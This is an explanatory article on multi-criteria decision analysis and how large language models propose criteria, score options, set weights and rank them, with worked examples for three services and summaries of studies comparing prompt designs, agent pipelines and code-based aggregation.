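# Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis with Large Language Models

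## What it takes to rank options against several criteria

Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is a branch of operations research that helps people choose among options when none is best on every criterion. Governments use it to compare transport schemes and sites for nuclear waste, and consumer magazines use a simplified form of it in tables comparing toasters or cars. People now ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to make many such comparisons. They paste in a table, or just name some products, and ask which is best. To judge the answer, they need some idea of what such a ranking requires, most of which decision analysts worked out long before language models existed.

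In a 1772 letter, Benjamin Franklin advised the chemist Joseph Priestley to list the reasons for and against a decision in two columns, estimate the weight of each, and strike out reasons that balanced. *Multi-criteria analysis*, a manual for British public bodies, reprints the letter as perhaps the earliest example of the additive model, which is still standard.

### Options, criteria and dominance

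Take a company that has to pick one of three services. The services are its options, and it compares them on three criteria.

| Option | Accuracy | Cost | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service A | 92% | $40 | 97.0% |
| Service B | 85% | $15 | 99.0% |
| Service C | 88% | $25 | 99.5% |

The easiest check on a table like this is for dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Suppose a fourth service offered 84% accuracy and 98.0% reliability for $30. B is better on all three criteria, so the company could drop the fourth service without deciding how much cost matters. People sometimes miss this. In the manual's running example, a family compares seven toasters on six criteria without noticing that one is at least as good as another on all six and better on three.

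Dominance depends on the list of criteria being complete. If someone still wants the dominated service, it may have an advantage missing from the list, and the manual recommends looking for one before moving on.

None of A, B and C dominates another, since A is the most accurate, B the cheapest and C the most reliable. This is the usual situation. Keeney and Raiffa's chapter *Tradeoffs under Certainty* (1993) reduces the remaining problem to how much achievement on one objective the decision-maker will give up to gain a fixed amount on another. The table doesn't contain that information, so the company needs a trade-off rule, meaning whatever settles a comparison when each option is better on some criterion.

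### Value scales

Percentages and dollars can't be meaningfully added, so the usual next step is to convert each figure to a score on a common scale. Here the scale runs from 0 for the worst figure among the three services to 1 for the best (many analysts use 0 to 100). From worst to best, accuracy runs from 80% to 95%, cost from $50 to $10, and reliability from 95% to 100%. A's accuracy score is then (92 − 80) / (95 − 80) = 0.80. Because lower cost is better, A's cost score is (50 − 40) / (50 − 10) = 0.25.

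| Option | Accuracy score | Cost score | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.875 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.53 | 0.625 | 0.90 |

These numbers already depend on two judgements. The first is the choice of a linear scale, which treats every step of the same size as equally valuable. This is often good enough but sometimes clearly wrong. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) gives the example of a crisis line, where going from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points out of 100 and going from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. For reliability in the table, gains near the top may instead be worth more. Moving from 99.0% to 99.5% halves the failures, while moving from 97.0% to 97.5% removes a sixth of them, yet both steps add 0.10 on the linear scale.

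The other judgement is where each scale begins and ends. The company could have set each scale to run from the worst to the best of the three services, so that accuracy ran from 85% to 92%. Analysts call this local scaling. The table uses global scaling, which leaves room for services not yet on the list. Either is legitimate, and the choice shouldn't change the ranking as long as the company adjusts the weights to match the scales.

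### Weights and the additive model

A weight expresses how much a full-scale improvement on one criterion counts relative to the others, and the weights sum to 1. The additive model multiplies each score by its criterion's weight and adds the results:

V(a) = w₁s₁(a) + w₂s₂(a) + … + wₙsₙ(a)

Here V(a) is the total for option a, w₁ is the weight of the first criterion, s₁(a) is the option's score on that criterion, and so on for all n criteria. *Efficient Weight Ranking in Multi-Criteria Decision Support Systems* (Lakmayer and Danielson, 2025) describes this model as the most widely used in its family.

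With weights of 0.5 for accuracy, 0.3 for cost and 0.2 for reliability, service A's total is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.555. The table below shows the totals for these weights and two other sets, calculated from unrounded scores.

| Weights (accuracy / cost / reliability) | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.2 | 0.555 | 0.589 | 0.634 | C |
| 0.7 / 0.2 / 0.1 | 0.650 | 0.488 | 0.588 | A |
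| 0.2 / 0.6 / 0.2 | 0.390 | 0.752 | 0.662 | B |

Each service ranks first under one of the three sets of weights, even though the facts about the services stay the same. The ranking therefore depends on whose weights the company uses.

Translating the weights back into money makes Keeney and Raiffa's question concrete. Under the first set, one percentage point of accuracy is worth 0.5/15 of a unit of value and one dollar is worth 0.3/40, so the company is in effect willing to pay about $4.44 for a point of accuracy. Under the second set it would pay $9.33, and under the third about 89 cents. Someone who finds "accuracy 0.7, cost 0.2" hard to judge may find it much easier to judge whether a point of accuracy is worth nine dollars.

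The same arithmetic shows why a weight is meaningful only relative to its scale. Suppose the company switches to local scaling but keeps the weights at 0.5/0.3/0.2. The totals become 0.500 for A, 0.460 for B and 0.594 for C. C still wins, but A now ranks above B, only because the accuracy scale covers 7 points instead of 15 and still carries half the weight. Shrinking each weight in proportion to its scale, then rescaling the weights to sum to 1, gives roughly 0.45/0.36/0.19 and restores the original order.

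In *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, Keeney (1975) described an additive model with twelve criteria that a planning committee at the engineering consultancy Woodward-Clyde had built in 1972 to measure progress towards the firm's goals. The first flaw he listed was that the committee had set the weights without explicitly considering the range of each criterion. The committee and the board still thought the model was a big improvement on objectives they had only talked about.

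The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty began developing in 1971, derives its weights from pairwise judgements of how many times more important one criterion is than another. Saaty (2008), in *Decision making with the analytic hierarchy process*, accepts that these judgements may contradict one another, and the method's consistency ratio measures how far they do.

### When adding up is legitimate

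The additive model holds only if the criteria are preferentially independent, a condition Eisenführ, Weber and Langer (2010) also state. This means that a person can score the options on one criterion without looking at the others. Criteria can be statistically correlated and still meet this condition. Cars with nicer interiors tend to cost more, but most people can rank interiors without seeing the prices. The condition can fail when someone chooses wine for a meal, because the bottle they prefer may depend on the main dish.

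According to the Government Analysis Function, a practical warning sign of this is a person declining to give a judgement because "it depends" on another criterion. For example, if the company values reliability only once accuracy is above 87%, the weighted sum will misstate its preferences. Analysts can often fix this by merging the two criteria or setting a minimum on one of them. Otherwise, they use more complicated formulas, usually involving multiplication.

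The zero on each scale is arbitrary, so ratios between totals are meaningless and only differences can be compared. Under the first set of weights, it is correct to say that C's lead over B (0.045) is about a third larger than B's lead over A (0.034), but not that C is 14% better than A. The totals also can't show that C is worth buying, because buying nothing wasn't one of the options compared.

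Sources disagree about whether cost should be one of the weighted criteria. The Government Analysis Function wants analysts to leave it out, score the benefits, and then compare those scores with the price. For the three services, with accuracy and reliability still weighted 5 to 2, the benefit totals are 0.686 for A at $40, 0.638 for C at $25 and 0.467 for B at $15. The company then has to decide whether A's small extra benefit over C is worth another $15. This approach suits public spending, where the result has to be considered alongside a cost-benefit analysis. The family choosing a toaster in *Multi-criteria analysis* includes price among the criteria and gives it the largest weight. That seems fine for an ordinary purchase, provided the buyer has thought about what the price weight implies.

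### Rules with vetoes and strict priorities

The additive model is compensatory, meaning that a strength on one criterion can make up for a weakness on another. This rule is sometimes wrong. If the service runs something that must not fail, 97.0% reliability may be unacceptable no matter how high the accuracy is.

The simplest alternative is a veto. If the company requires at least 98% reliability, A is excluded whatever the weights. Under the accuracy-heavy weights, which would have put A first, C now beats B by 0.588 to 0.488. The company can still use the additive model to score the remaining options. But if it sets the minimum after seeing the figures, a manager who dislikes A can exclude it by choosing 98% and still appear prudent.

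Strict priority, or lexicographic ordering, compares the options on the most important criterion and uses the next one only to break ties. A wins if accuracy comes first, B if cost does, and C if reliability does. The rule is easy to state but very crude, because when accuracy comes first, a service that is 0.1 points more accurate wins even at ten times the price.

Outranking methods, which originated in France in the 1960s, fall somewhere in between. ELECTRE I, an early one, makes two checks on each pair of options. To test whether C outranks B, it first adds up the weights of the criteria on which C does at least as well. These are accuracy and reliability, and their weights total 0.7. It then takes B's advantage on the criterion where C loses and divides it by the widest gap between any two options on that criterion. B is $10 cheaper and the widest gap in cost is $25, so the result is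 0.4. If the analyst requires the first number to be above 0.6 and the second below 0.5, C outranks B. Between A and C the weights split 0.5 to 0.5, so neither outranks the other and the method leaves them incomparable. Unlike a tie, this means that the evidence and the thresholds don't settle how the two compare, which is sometimes the right conclusion. The main criticism of outranking is that the thresholds are rather arbitrary.

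The manual favours the additive model for most public decisions, on the grounds that non-compensatory rules rarely separate the options and that a weighted sum leaves a clearer audit trail. That seems right as a default, but anyone with a genuine veto has to declare it, because a weighted sum will otherwise let good scores on other criteria outweigh it without warning.

### Five jobs for a language model

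A language model can perform five steps in this procedure. It can propose the criteria, score the options, set the weights, combine the scores and weights into a ranking, and explain the result. A person who asks a model "which of these services is best?" hands over all five steps, usually without realizing it.

The jobs call for different kinds of authority. The Government Analysis Function separates subject-matter experts, who supply evidence about performance and should keep their preferences out of it, from decision stakeholders, whose preferences the analysis is meant to represent. A model that scores options stands in for the experts, and others can check its scores against evidence, such as whether A is in fact 92% accurate.

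A model that sets weights takes the place of the stakeholders, and there is no outside fact to check the weights against. If it chooses 0.5/0.3/0.2, it has chosen service C on the company's behalf. Proposing criteria requires both knowledge of how services differ and a judgment about which differences matter to this buyer.

Once the rule is fixed, aggregation is arithmetic that a spreadsheet does perfectly. But if the user supplies only the table of facts, with no weights, priorities or vetoes, the model has no basis for combining them. Any winner it then names is an unsupported verdict, because the stated criteria and trade-off rule don't determine one. The model could instead prompt the user for weights, or list which service wins under which priorities.

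A good explanation shows how each criterion contributes to the total. Under the first set of weights, C scores 0.133 lower than A on accuracy but 0.113 higher on cost and 0.100 higher on reliability, so its total is 0.079 higher.

### Four standards of success

Whether a model has ranked well depends on the standard, and results on one standard say little about the others.

The easiest requirement to check is whether the model follows the stated rule. Given the table, the scales and the weights 0.5/0.3/0.2, the answer is C, so a model that returns A has made an error, whatever A's merits. The Government Analysis Function calls MCDA prescriptive in this sense, because it indicates what to choose if the decision-maker is consistent with preferences already stated.

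A model can calculate flawlessly and still recommend an option that the people concerned wouldn't choose. If it chose its own weights, it might recommend C to a company that cares mostly about cost and would have wanted B. Agreement with people's preferences is hard to measure, because those preferences are often imprecise. Lakmayer and Danielson note that decision-makers typically can't give exact weights and can offer only a ranking of the criteria, perhaps with some sense of the distances between them. People may also disagree among themselves. The manual treats whose preferences count as ultimately a political question, and suggests carrying two or more sets of weights forward when a group can't settle on one.

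Consistency means that the ranking stays the same under changes that shouldn't matter, such as listing the services in another order, and that separate judgements don't contradict each other. Bouyssou and Pirlot explain in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* that numbers can represent preferences only if the preferences are complete (any two options can be compared) and transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C). If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no choice of weights can produce totals that match its preferences. Consistency is not enough, however, since a model that always picked the most expensive service would be consistent but useless.

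The last standard is faithfulness, the degree to which a model's stated reasons match what drove its choice. A model may recommend C and cite its reliability when the choice was driven by the price or by C's place in the list. The recommendation and the reasons can both look sensible, so reading them won't expose the mismatch, but changing the inputs might. Under the first set of weights, cutting C's reliability to 97.0% lowers its total to 0.534, which puts C last and B first. If a model was told to use those weights, cited C's reliability, and still recommends C after the cut, reliability was probably not the reason.

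## Asking for a ranking in one request, guided steps or separate calls

Someone who wants a model to rank services A, B and C has to decide how much of the procedure to spell out and how many requests to split it into. These decisions affect the cost and how much of the ranking the user can check. They can also change the ranking itself, and more structure doesn't always improve it.

### Four prompt designs

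The simplest design is a direct request:

> Here are three services with their accuracy, cost and reliability. Rank them from best to worst. [table]

Asking for a ranking in one request invites an unsupported answer if the prompt doesn't include weights. Even with weights, a ranking without an explanation is hard to check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of how people use models as graders, similarly criticizes single overall scores because they don't show the reasons for a judgment or where a problem lies.

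A guided prompt also takes one request, but it prescribes the steps:

> Rank the services below. Convert each figure to a score from 0 to 1, using the ranges 80–95% for accuracy, $50–$10 for cost and 95–100% for reliability. Weight the scores 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Show every score, every product and the totals before you give the ranking. [table]

The user can check the reply line by line: A's accuracy score should be 0.80, and C should rank first with 0.634. A looser version also asks the model to pick the criteria and weights, and its reply looks just as orderly even though the user didn't set the weights.

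A multi-turn sequence splits the work over several requests in one conversation:

1. List three to five criteria for choosing among these services, with a range for each. [table]
2. Score each service on those criteria and give each criterion a weight.
3. Work out the totals from those scores and weights, and rank the services.

The user can correct the criteria before the model scores the options, and replace the weights before it adds up the scores. In the multi-agent variant, a separate agent (a copy of the model with its own instructions) handles each step and receives the previous step's output. Developers can write the agents' instructions by hand or have a coordinating model create the agents as it goes.

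The last design asks the model for one small judgement at a time and leaves the rest to ordinary code. For three services and three criteria, a program fills in a prompt like this nine times:

> Score service B on reliability, where 0 means 95% and 1 means 100%. Evidence: [B's service record]. Return the score and the sentence that supports it.

The code then multiplies, adds and sorts, so the weights can't change halfway through. The code needs the replies in a fixed format. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that uses five models as graders, forces every reply into a predefined JSON structure, which removes parsing failures. For A, B and C, the table already contains the figures, so code can calculate the scores as well and no model is needed. Separate calls are useful when the evidence is text, such as customer reviews or a support contract.

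The table counts the calls for n options and m criteria.

| Design | Calls | 3 options, 3 criteria | 10 options, 6 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Guided prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three-step sequence | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Separate call for each option | n | 3 | 10 |
| Separate call for each cell | n × m | 9 | 60 |
| Separate call for each pair of options on each criterion | m × n(n − 1)/2 | 9 | 270 |

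If the model also compares the criteria in pairs to produce weights, that adds m(m − 1)/2 calls, which is 3 in the small case and 15 in the large one. Hand-built agents take one call each, whatever the size of the table.

### A test on legal questions

Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026) make the fullest comparison of the first three designs in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*. They built a dataset, LEGAL-AHP, from LegalBench, an existing collection of legal reasoning tasks. Ten pairs of law students worked through the questions with AHP, defining three to seven criteria, comparing them, calculating weights and choosing an answer. The students used most of the 525 questions for training and 75 for the real exercise. The researchers then discarded 12 of the 20 sets of annotations for having invalid criteria or too high a consistency ratio, which left 60 questions.

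The 60 questions come in four kinds, with 15 of each. They ask how distinctive a trademark is, whether a judge may ethically do something, which body of law governs a contract, and which part of a court decision a passage comes from.

Four small models from 2023 and 2024 answered the questions, and the researchers averaged accuracy over three runs. Every design included the same five to eight worked examples. The researchers asked for three to five criteria, pairwise comparisons on AHP's 1-to-9 scale and a ranking, either all in a single AHP prompt or one at a time in a three-step sequence. The hand-built version had four agents, which summarized the question, proposed criteria, weighted them and decided. In the generated version, which the researchers ran on only two of the models, a coordinating agent created the other agents.

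| Design | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 68.3% | 68.3% | 71.7% | 73.3% |
| One AHP prompt | 66.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% | 78.3% |
| Three steps | 43.3% | 43.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Hand-built agents | 36.7% | 66.7% | 68.3% | 61.7% |
| Generated agents | – | – | 65.0% | 81.7% |

Of the 14 results with added structure, 12 are worse than the same model's direct answer. The two exceptions are small improvements by GPT-4o-mini, the strongest of the four models. An improvement from 73.3% to 81.7% means 49 right answers instead of 44. GPT-4o-mini answered five more questions about passages from court decisions and one more ethics question correctly, but one fewer trademark question. Even if no other answers changed, seven coin flips would split at least as unevenly as six to one about 12% of the time, so the gain may well be luck.

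Mistral's fall from 41 right answers to 22 with hand-built agents is too large for that explanation. On the yes-or-no ethics questions, its score fell from 13 out of 15 to 3. Guessing would get about half of these right, so bad reasoning alone probably doesn't explain the result. Mistral may often have failed to return a usable answer.

The ranking of the designs also depends on the answer key. When Han and colleagues scored GPT-4o-mini against the students' own decisions instead of LegalBench's answers, the single AHP prompt reached 80.0% and the generated agents 69.3%. A design could also produce better criteria without giving more correct answers. Another model judged which design's criteria came closest to the students', and for GPT-4o-mini it chose the three-step sequence 40 times out of 75 and the single prompt 13 times, even though the three-step sequence gave fewer correct answers.

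A more basic problem with using these questions to evaluate MCDA is that their answers don't depend on anyone's preferences. For example, a contract for the sale of a microwave falls under the Uniform Commercial Code, the US rules on selling goods. The study can show whether a long procedure leads a model to wrong answers, but not whether the resulting weights would suit the person who has to live with the decision.

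Han and colleagues also tried two rankings. They gave GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5 the top ten universities from a published league table and had the models rank them, either directly or with generated agents. Kendall's tau measures agreement with the published order, from 1 if every pair of universities is in the same order to −1 if every pair is reversed.

| League table | Model | Direct | Generated agents |
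|---|---|---|---|
| QS | GPT-4o-mini | 0.378 | 0.422 |
| QS | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.244 | 0.200 |
| U.S. News | GPT-4o-mini | 0.689 | 0.600 |
| U.S. News | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.378 | 0.600 |

Two results improved and two got worse. With ten universities, putting one more pair in the right order raises tau by 0.044, so each of the QS changes amounts to a single pair. The only big gain, Qwen2.5's on U.S. News, may be overstated, since the ranking printed in the paper gives a tau of 0.511. League tables do involve trade-offs between criteria, but the publisher sets them. A model can score well by guessing the publisher's weights or by remembering the table.

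### Training a model on reference answers

*One for All* (Wang, Zhang and Mu, 2025) reports much larger gains from fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the task. Its models graded suppliers, customer satisfaction and air quality on short scales such as Good to Poor. The paper measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and mistaken grades.

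With a plain prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet scored between 0.31 and 0.60. Adding a few worked examples raised Claude 3 Sonnet's scores to between 0.71 and 0.75. Also adding an instruction to reason step by step raised the air quality score to 0.78 but lowered the supplier score from 0.72 to 0.62 and the satisfaction score from 0.75 to 0.65. Three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored between 0.92 and 0.99 after fine-tuning on 500 examples. Wang and colleagues describe the overall improvement as a rise from about 60% to about 95% accuracy and call the result human-expert level.

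That description depends on what the reference answers measure. For the suppliers, they appear to come from a formula that combines AHP weights with fuzzy scoring. Some of the weights are strange: late delivery has a weight of 7.46% and on-time delivery 4.45%, and standard shipping counts for about ten times as much as same-day shipping. A model that reproduces these grades has learned the formula, including its strange weights, and anyone who has the formula can run it in a spreadsheet. The satisfaction data are synthetic, so those grades don't come from real customers.

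The experiment shows that a small model can learn a fixed grading rule from a few hundred cases. This could help an organization that trusts its past decisions but has never written down the rule behind them. It wouldn't help the company choosing among A, B and C, which has no record of past decisions and whose priorities may differ from everyone else's.

### Changes of method during a conversation

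Accuracy figures don't show what goes wrong between the steps. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Bohanec, Rajkovič and Rajkovič (2025) took two chatbots, ChatGPT-o3 and DeepSeek-V3, through every stage of an analysis with DEX (Decision EXpert), a method the researchers have used for decades. DEX uses verbal grades instead of numbers, arranges the criteria in a tree and combines them with tables of rules. For example, a rule might rate the purchase cost as medium when the price is low and the registration fee is high. In the test, run in June 2025, the researchers played a buyer in Slovenia who wanted an electric car for up to €35,000.

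The early stages went very well. Both chatbots produced long, organized lists of criteria in about a minute, which the researchers consider language models' most important contribution to MCDA. ChatGPT turned its list into a tree that needed 20 rule tables, and the researchers compared the tree's quality to the work of the best university students. The chatbots also found real cars and prices online, although some of the data were old.

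The problems began when ChatGPT evaluated the cars. According to its explanation, it had combined the three main branches of the tree with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and rounded the average. DEX instead uses rule tables, which ChatGPT had been building earlier in the conversation. The explanation also mentioned so few criteria that the researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had used the rest. In another session, ChatGPT wrote out a weighted sum with six terms but gave the total as 3.15 instead of 3.2.

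Unannounced changes like these can alter which option ranks first. Suppose a model drops reliability between the second and third requests about services A, B and C, and keeps the weights of accuracy and cost in a 5 to 3 ratio. A's total becomes 0.594 and C's 0.568, so A ranks first instead of C. A fluent summary wouldn't draw attention to the missing criterion.

Bohanec and colleagues therefore recommend using models to propose criteria, find options and draft explanations, but not to elicit preferences or calculate results. In their hybrid workflow, the model exports the tree of criteria to a file, and a program called DEXiWin handles the rules and the evaluation. The chatbots couldn't write DEXiWin's own format, even with an example to copy, but they could write a simpler format from a formal definition, and a script then converts the file.

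These are expert impressions from a few sessions that were not systematically repeated, so they show that such changes happen but not how often. Both chatbots are also now well behind the best models. Other research gives some support to the favourable verdict on brainstorming. INFORMS's *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality* describes research in which combining two prompting techniques produced shorter and more logical lists of objectives, though experts still had to refine them.

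### Leaving the combination to code

If models lose track of a method, one remedy is to have them make only the judgements and let a program run the method. *DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) did this for decisions with uncertain outcomes. In one test case, a farmer wants to plant the fruit that will bring in the most revenue next year.

The model first lists unknown factors, such as the weather and changes in yield, with a few possible values for each. It rates every value on a verbal scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". Code converts the ratings to probabilities and uses them to draw a sample of possible futures. The model then ranks small batches of combinations, such as apples in a continued drought and avocados in milder weather. From these rankings, code estimates a utility for each combination, using a standard statistical method (the Bradley–Terry model) that gives higher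 values to combinations that win more of their comparisons. The last step averages over the sampled futures:

EU(a) ≈ (1/|S|) Σ U(θ, a), summed over the futures θ in S

Here EU(a) is the expected utility of option a, S is the set of sampled futures, |S| is their number, and U(θ, a) is the utility of choosing a if future θ occurs. The program recommends the option with the highest average.

Liu and colleagues compared DeLLMa with a direct prompt, a majority vote over five direct answers, and a chain of three prompts that asked GPT-4 for the unknown factors, then their likelihood, then a decision. The chain resembles DeLLMa but leaves every step to the model. DeLLMa did better than all three alternatives, and it also improved on direct prompting with Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5. In its best configurations, DeLLMa chose the right fruit in 73.3% of problems and the right stock in 64.2%. The reasoning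 model o1-preview, given a direct prompt, scored 33.3% and 35.0%, compared with about 30% for picking at random.

The forecasts themselves did little to improve GPT-4's accuracy. When Liu and colleagues replaced its probabilities with equal ones, in a smaller configuration, accuracy fell only from 60.0% to 58.3%, or two problems out of 120. Most of the benefit probably came from making the model compare options under many specific circumstances. Claude 3 solved ten fewer problems in the same test, so this may not hold for every model. All those comparisons also require much more computation. With four fruits, the largest version needed 10 calls and about 42 times as much text as the direct prompt.

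The 120 fruit problems vary less than their number suggests, because they are all the possible sets of two or more fruits from the same seven, and revenue in a single year determines every answer. The best fruit appears in 63 of the sets, so a method that identifies it answers more than half the problems correctly. The stock problems likewise use seven stocks in one month. Each test also has just one goal, revenue or return, so neither involves a trade-off between criteria. DeLLMa is good evidence for dividing the work between model and code, but the size of its advantage could easily differ with other fruits or in another year.

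Other researchers divide the task in similar ways. *LAMDA* describes a workflow in which a model reads an account of a decision and drafts an influence diagram, a chart of the choices, uncertainties and values involved and how they affect one another. The workflow checks the draft and has the model regenerate any parts that fail. On a new set of typical problems under risk, this led to better decisions than the models made alone or with step-by-step prompting, although people still have to review the diagrams. In *DecisionFlow*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) have the model reason over a structured record of actions, attributes and constraints before it decides.

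### One criterion at a time or the whole list

A program can ask a model to score an option on one criterion per call or on all criteria at once. Separate calls are meant to prevent halo effects, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the scores on others. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested both approaches in September 2026 on three inexpensive current models. The models graded 1,021 texts, including essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers, which people had already graded on the same criteria. This took 1,021 requests with all criteria together and 5,003 with one criterion per request.

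| Model | Cost, whole list | Cost, one criterion at a time | Verdicts that differ between the two | Verdicts that differ when the whole-list request is repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.01 | $1.84 | 24.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $11.52 | $20.59 | 11.6% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $3.40 | $4.18 | 22.6% | 12.1% |

Making almost five times as many requests raised the cost by only about 80% for Luna and Gemini and 23% for DeepSeek. The increase was probably this small mainly because a model has to write out its reasoning on every criterion either way.

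The extra spending did not generally improve accuracy. In 27 comparisons, covering three models and nine sets of texts, the two approaches were equivalent to within five points in 16 and the results were inconclusive in 7. On essays by English learners, Luna and Gemini did about six points better with the whole list. Luna did 5.3 points worse with it on long answers to questions, and Gemini did 4.5 points worse on chatbot replies, but the evidence for these losses is weaker.

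Splitting the list changed individual verdicts more than repeating a request does. The two sets of runs were eight days apart, so model updates may explain some of the difference. The practical risk is that a close ranking depends on how the program structured its requests.

Both approaches return a separate verdict for each criterion, which is worth keeping even when the calls are combined. In one test in *Autorubric* (2026), graders caught 70% of the cases of brevity but only 14% of those of verbosity, a weakness that a single overall score would not have shown. However, a combined call loses more verdicts when it fails. DeepSeek lost 24 verdicts to five failed whole-list requests and nine verdicts to nine failed single-criterion requests.

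Rao and Callison-Burch had the models grade one text at a time and never asked them to weigh criteria or choose a winner, so their results apply to filling in the cells of a table, not to the ranking that follows.

### Choosing a design

The harm from a long procedure seems to shrink as models improve. In the legal test, Mistral and Llama 3 each lost 25 points when three steps replaced a direct request, while Qwen2.5 lost 5 and GPT-4o-mini lost 3.3. Current models are far stronger than any of these and should follow three steps easily, but this is still an expectation because none of these studies compares all four designs on a current model with a real trade-off between criteria.

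The gains from extra structure may shrink as well. When Rao and Callison-Burch also had their three models reason at greater length, accuracy stayed equivalent to within five points in 23 of 27 comparisons, while Gemini's bill doubled. With a current model, then, higher accuracy is a weak reason to add steps. Control is a better reason, because if the weights sit in a spreadsheet, the company can see them, change them and be sure that the same ones apply to every option.

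For A, B and C, the company should set the ranges and weights itself and calculate the ranking in the spreadsheet. It might ask a model whether the list lacks an important criterion. If the answer is ease of integration, which has to be judged from three sets of technical documentation, the company can score it with three more calls, one per option. With ten options and six criteria that all require reading documents, a sensible start is ten calls, one per option, and the company can check a few close results one criterion at a time.

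Many decisions don't need this much work. Bohanec and colleagues found chatbots much better suited to everyday purchases such as a phone, where an approximate answer will do. A guided prompt is enough for those. If the conversation runs to several turns, the user should ask the model to restate all the criteria, scores and weights in its last reply. The user should then add up the winner's total by hand.

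## Choosing criteria and scoring each option

The company comparing A, B and C began with three criteria and a complete table of figures. Most people have to choose the criteria and then fill in the table from documents, reviews or a model's memory, and a mistake in either step carries through to the ranking.

### A usable list of criteria

A good list of criteria is complete, free of overlap and measurable. It is complete if it covers every difference between the options that could change the choice. A criterion is measurable if two people with the same evidence would give roughly the same score, so "median time to answer a support ticket" is better than "good vendor". *GIM* applies similar rules to its graders' checklists, where each item covers exactly one aspect and is scored independently of the others.

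Overlapping criteria distort the result because the additive model counts the shared part twice. Suppose the company adds "quality of results" to its list at a language model's suggestion, and gives it the same weight as accuracy without noticing that both measure the same thing. The raw weights are now 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which sum to 1.5. After rescaling, accuracy and "quality of results" have a combined weight of 0.667, while cost has 0.2 and reliability 0.133. The totals become 0.637 for A, 0.601 for C and 0.504 for B. A now ranks above C, although the company has learned nothing new about the services.

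To test whether "accuracy" and "quality of results" overlap, the company can imagine two services with equal accuracy and ask whether it would still pay for better "quality of results". If it wouldn't, it should merge the two criteria. If it would, perhaps because one service's output is easier to read, it should replace "quality of results" with "readability".

Criteria can overlap even in a careful list. In *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation*, Bina, Luong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 score local climate policies on eleven criteria. One was access to places such as shops and schools, and another was improving or creating places worth visiting. The researchers explain the difference in their notes, but the definition they gave GPT-4 for the second criterion omits this explanation and uses better pedestrian access as an example. The definitions of health and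 human capabilities also both include exercise. A street redesign could therefore earn credit twice for the same benefit.

### Comparing the list with the evidence

*CritLens* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that compares a model's criteria with what customers write. The user states a goal, and GPT-5.2 proposes four to six broad criteria, each divided into two to four narrower ones. The prompt requires GPT-5.2 to explain why the criteria don't overlap and how they could be measured. The tool then splits customer reviews into short snippets and groups them by meaning, and GPT-5.2 judges which criterion, if any, each group concerns. Coverage is the share of snippets that fall under a criterion.

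In one case, a procurement executive used the tool to choose among 29 printers for remote workers, based on 4,627 reviews. GPT-5.2's initial 15 narrow criteria, such as wifi stability, Mac support and colour quality, covered only 59.1% of the snippets. Among the rest, the executive found a cluster of 158, most of them about printheads that clogged, failed or were expensive to clean. Adding "printhead reliability" as a criterion moved the second-placed printer into first place. After 13 rounds, which also added criteria such as paper handling and scanner software, coverage had reached 68.3% and the top three printers had stopped changing.

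The low coverage figure overstates how much the first list missed, because snippets that fit no group count as uncovered, and many reviews contain anecdotes or delivery complaints that are irrelevant to the choice. The change of winner is better evidence that the list was incomplete.

The second case had the opposite problem. A management professor used the tool to choose a Paris hotel for four executives on a three-day business trip. Four of GPT-5.2's criteria matched no review: distance to meetings, in-room workspace, meeting facilities and check-in efficiency. The professor judged that the model had inferred them from the idea of business travel, and deleted them.

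Any score that a model gave on those four criteria from the reviews would have been hallucinated. But deleting the criteria may have been a mistake, because whether a criterion belongs in the table depends on what matters to the travellers, not on whether the reviews cover it. Executives probably do care how far the hotel is from their meetings, and the distance could be taken from a map.

Both users had helped design the tool, and two cases can't show how often GPT-5.2's lists are flawed. But they do suggest a simple check for anyone with reviews or support tickets, which is to look for frequent complaints that no criterion covers and for criteria that no document mentions.

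### Scales with written anchors

A prompt that only requests a score from 1 to 10 leaves the meaning of the numbers undefined. Bina and colleagues used such a prompt to have GPT-4 rate a ban on gas-powered leaf blowers. GPT-4 gave the ban 6 out of 10 for helping a town adapt to climate change and "4 to 5" for cutting emissions, even though its explanation described the ban as primarily a way to cut emissions. The emissions reply also included endpoints that GPT-4 had made up, from "negligible impact" to "transformative". The two scores probably don't share a scale, so adding them makes little sense.

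Anchors, which are short descriptions of what particular scores mean, reduce this problem. Suppose the company adds ease of integration to its criteria and has a model read the documentation:

> Score service B on ease of integration, using only the attached documentation.
> 0 = staff would have to move data by hand.
> 0.5 = the service has a documented interface, but we would have to write the connector.
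> 1 = a connector for our current system already exists.
> Return the score, the sentence that supports it (copied word for word) and the page number. If the documentation doesn't contain enough information to choose a score, return "unknown" instead of a score.

The company should write the anchors itself, because they reflect a preference. Scoring a documented interface at 0.5 means treating it as worth half as much as a finished connector.

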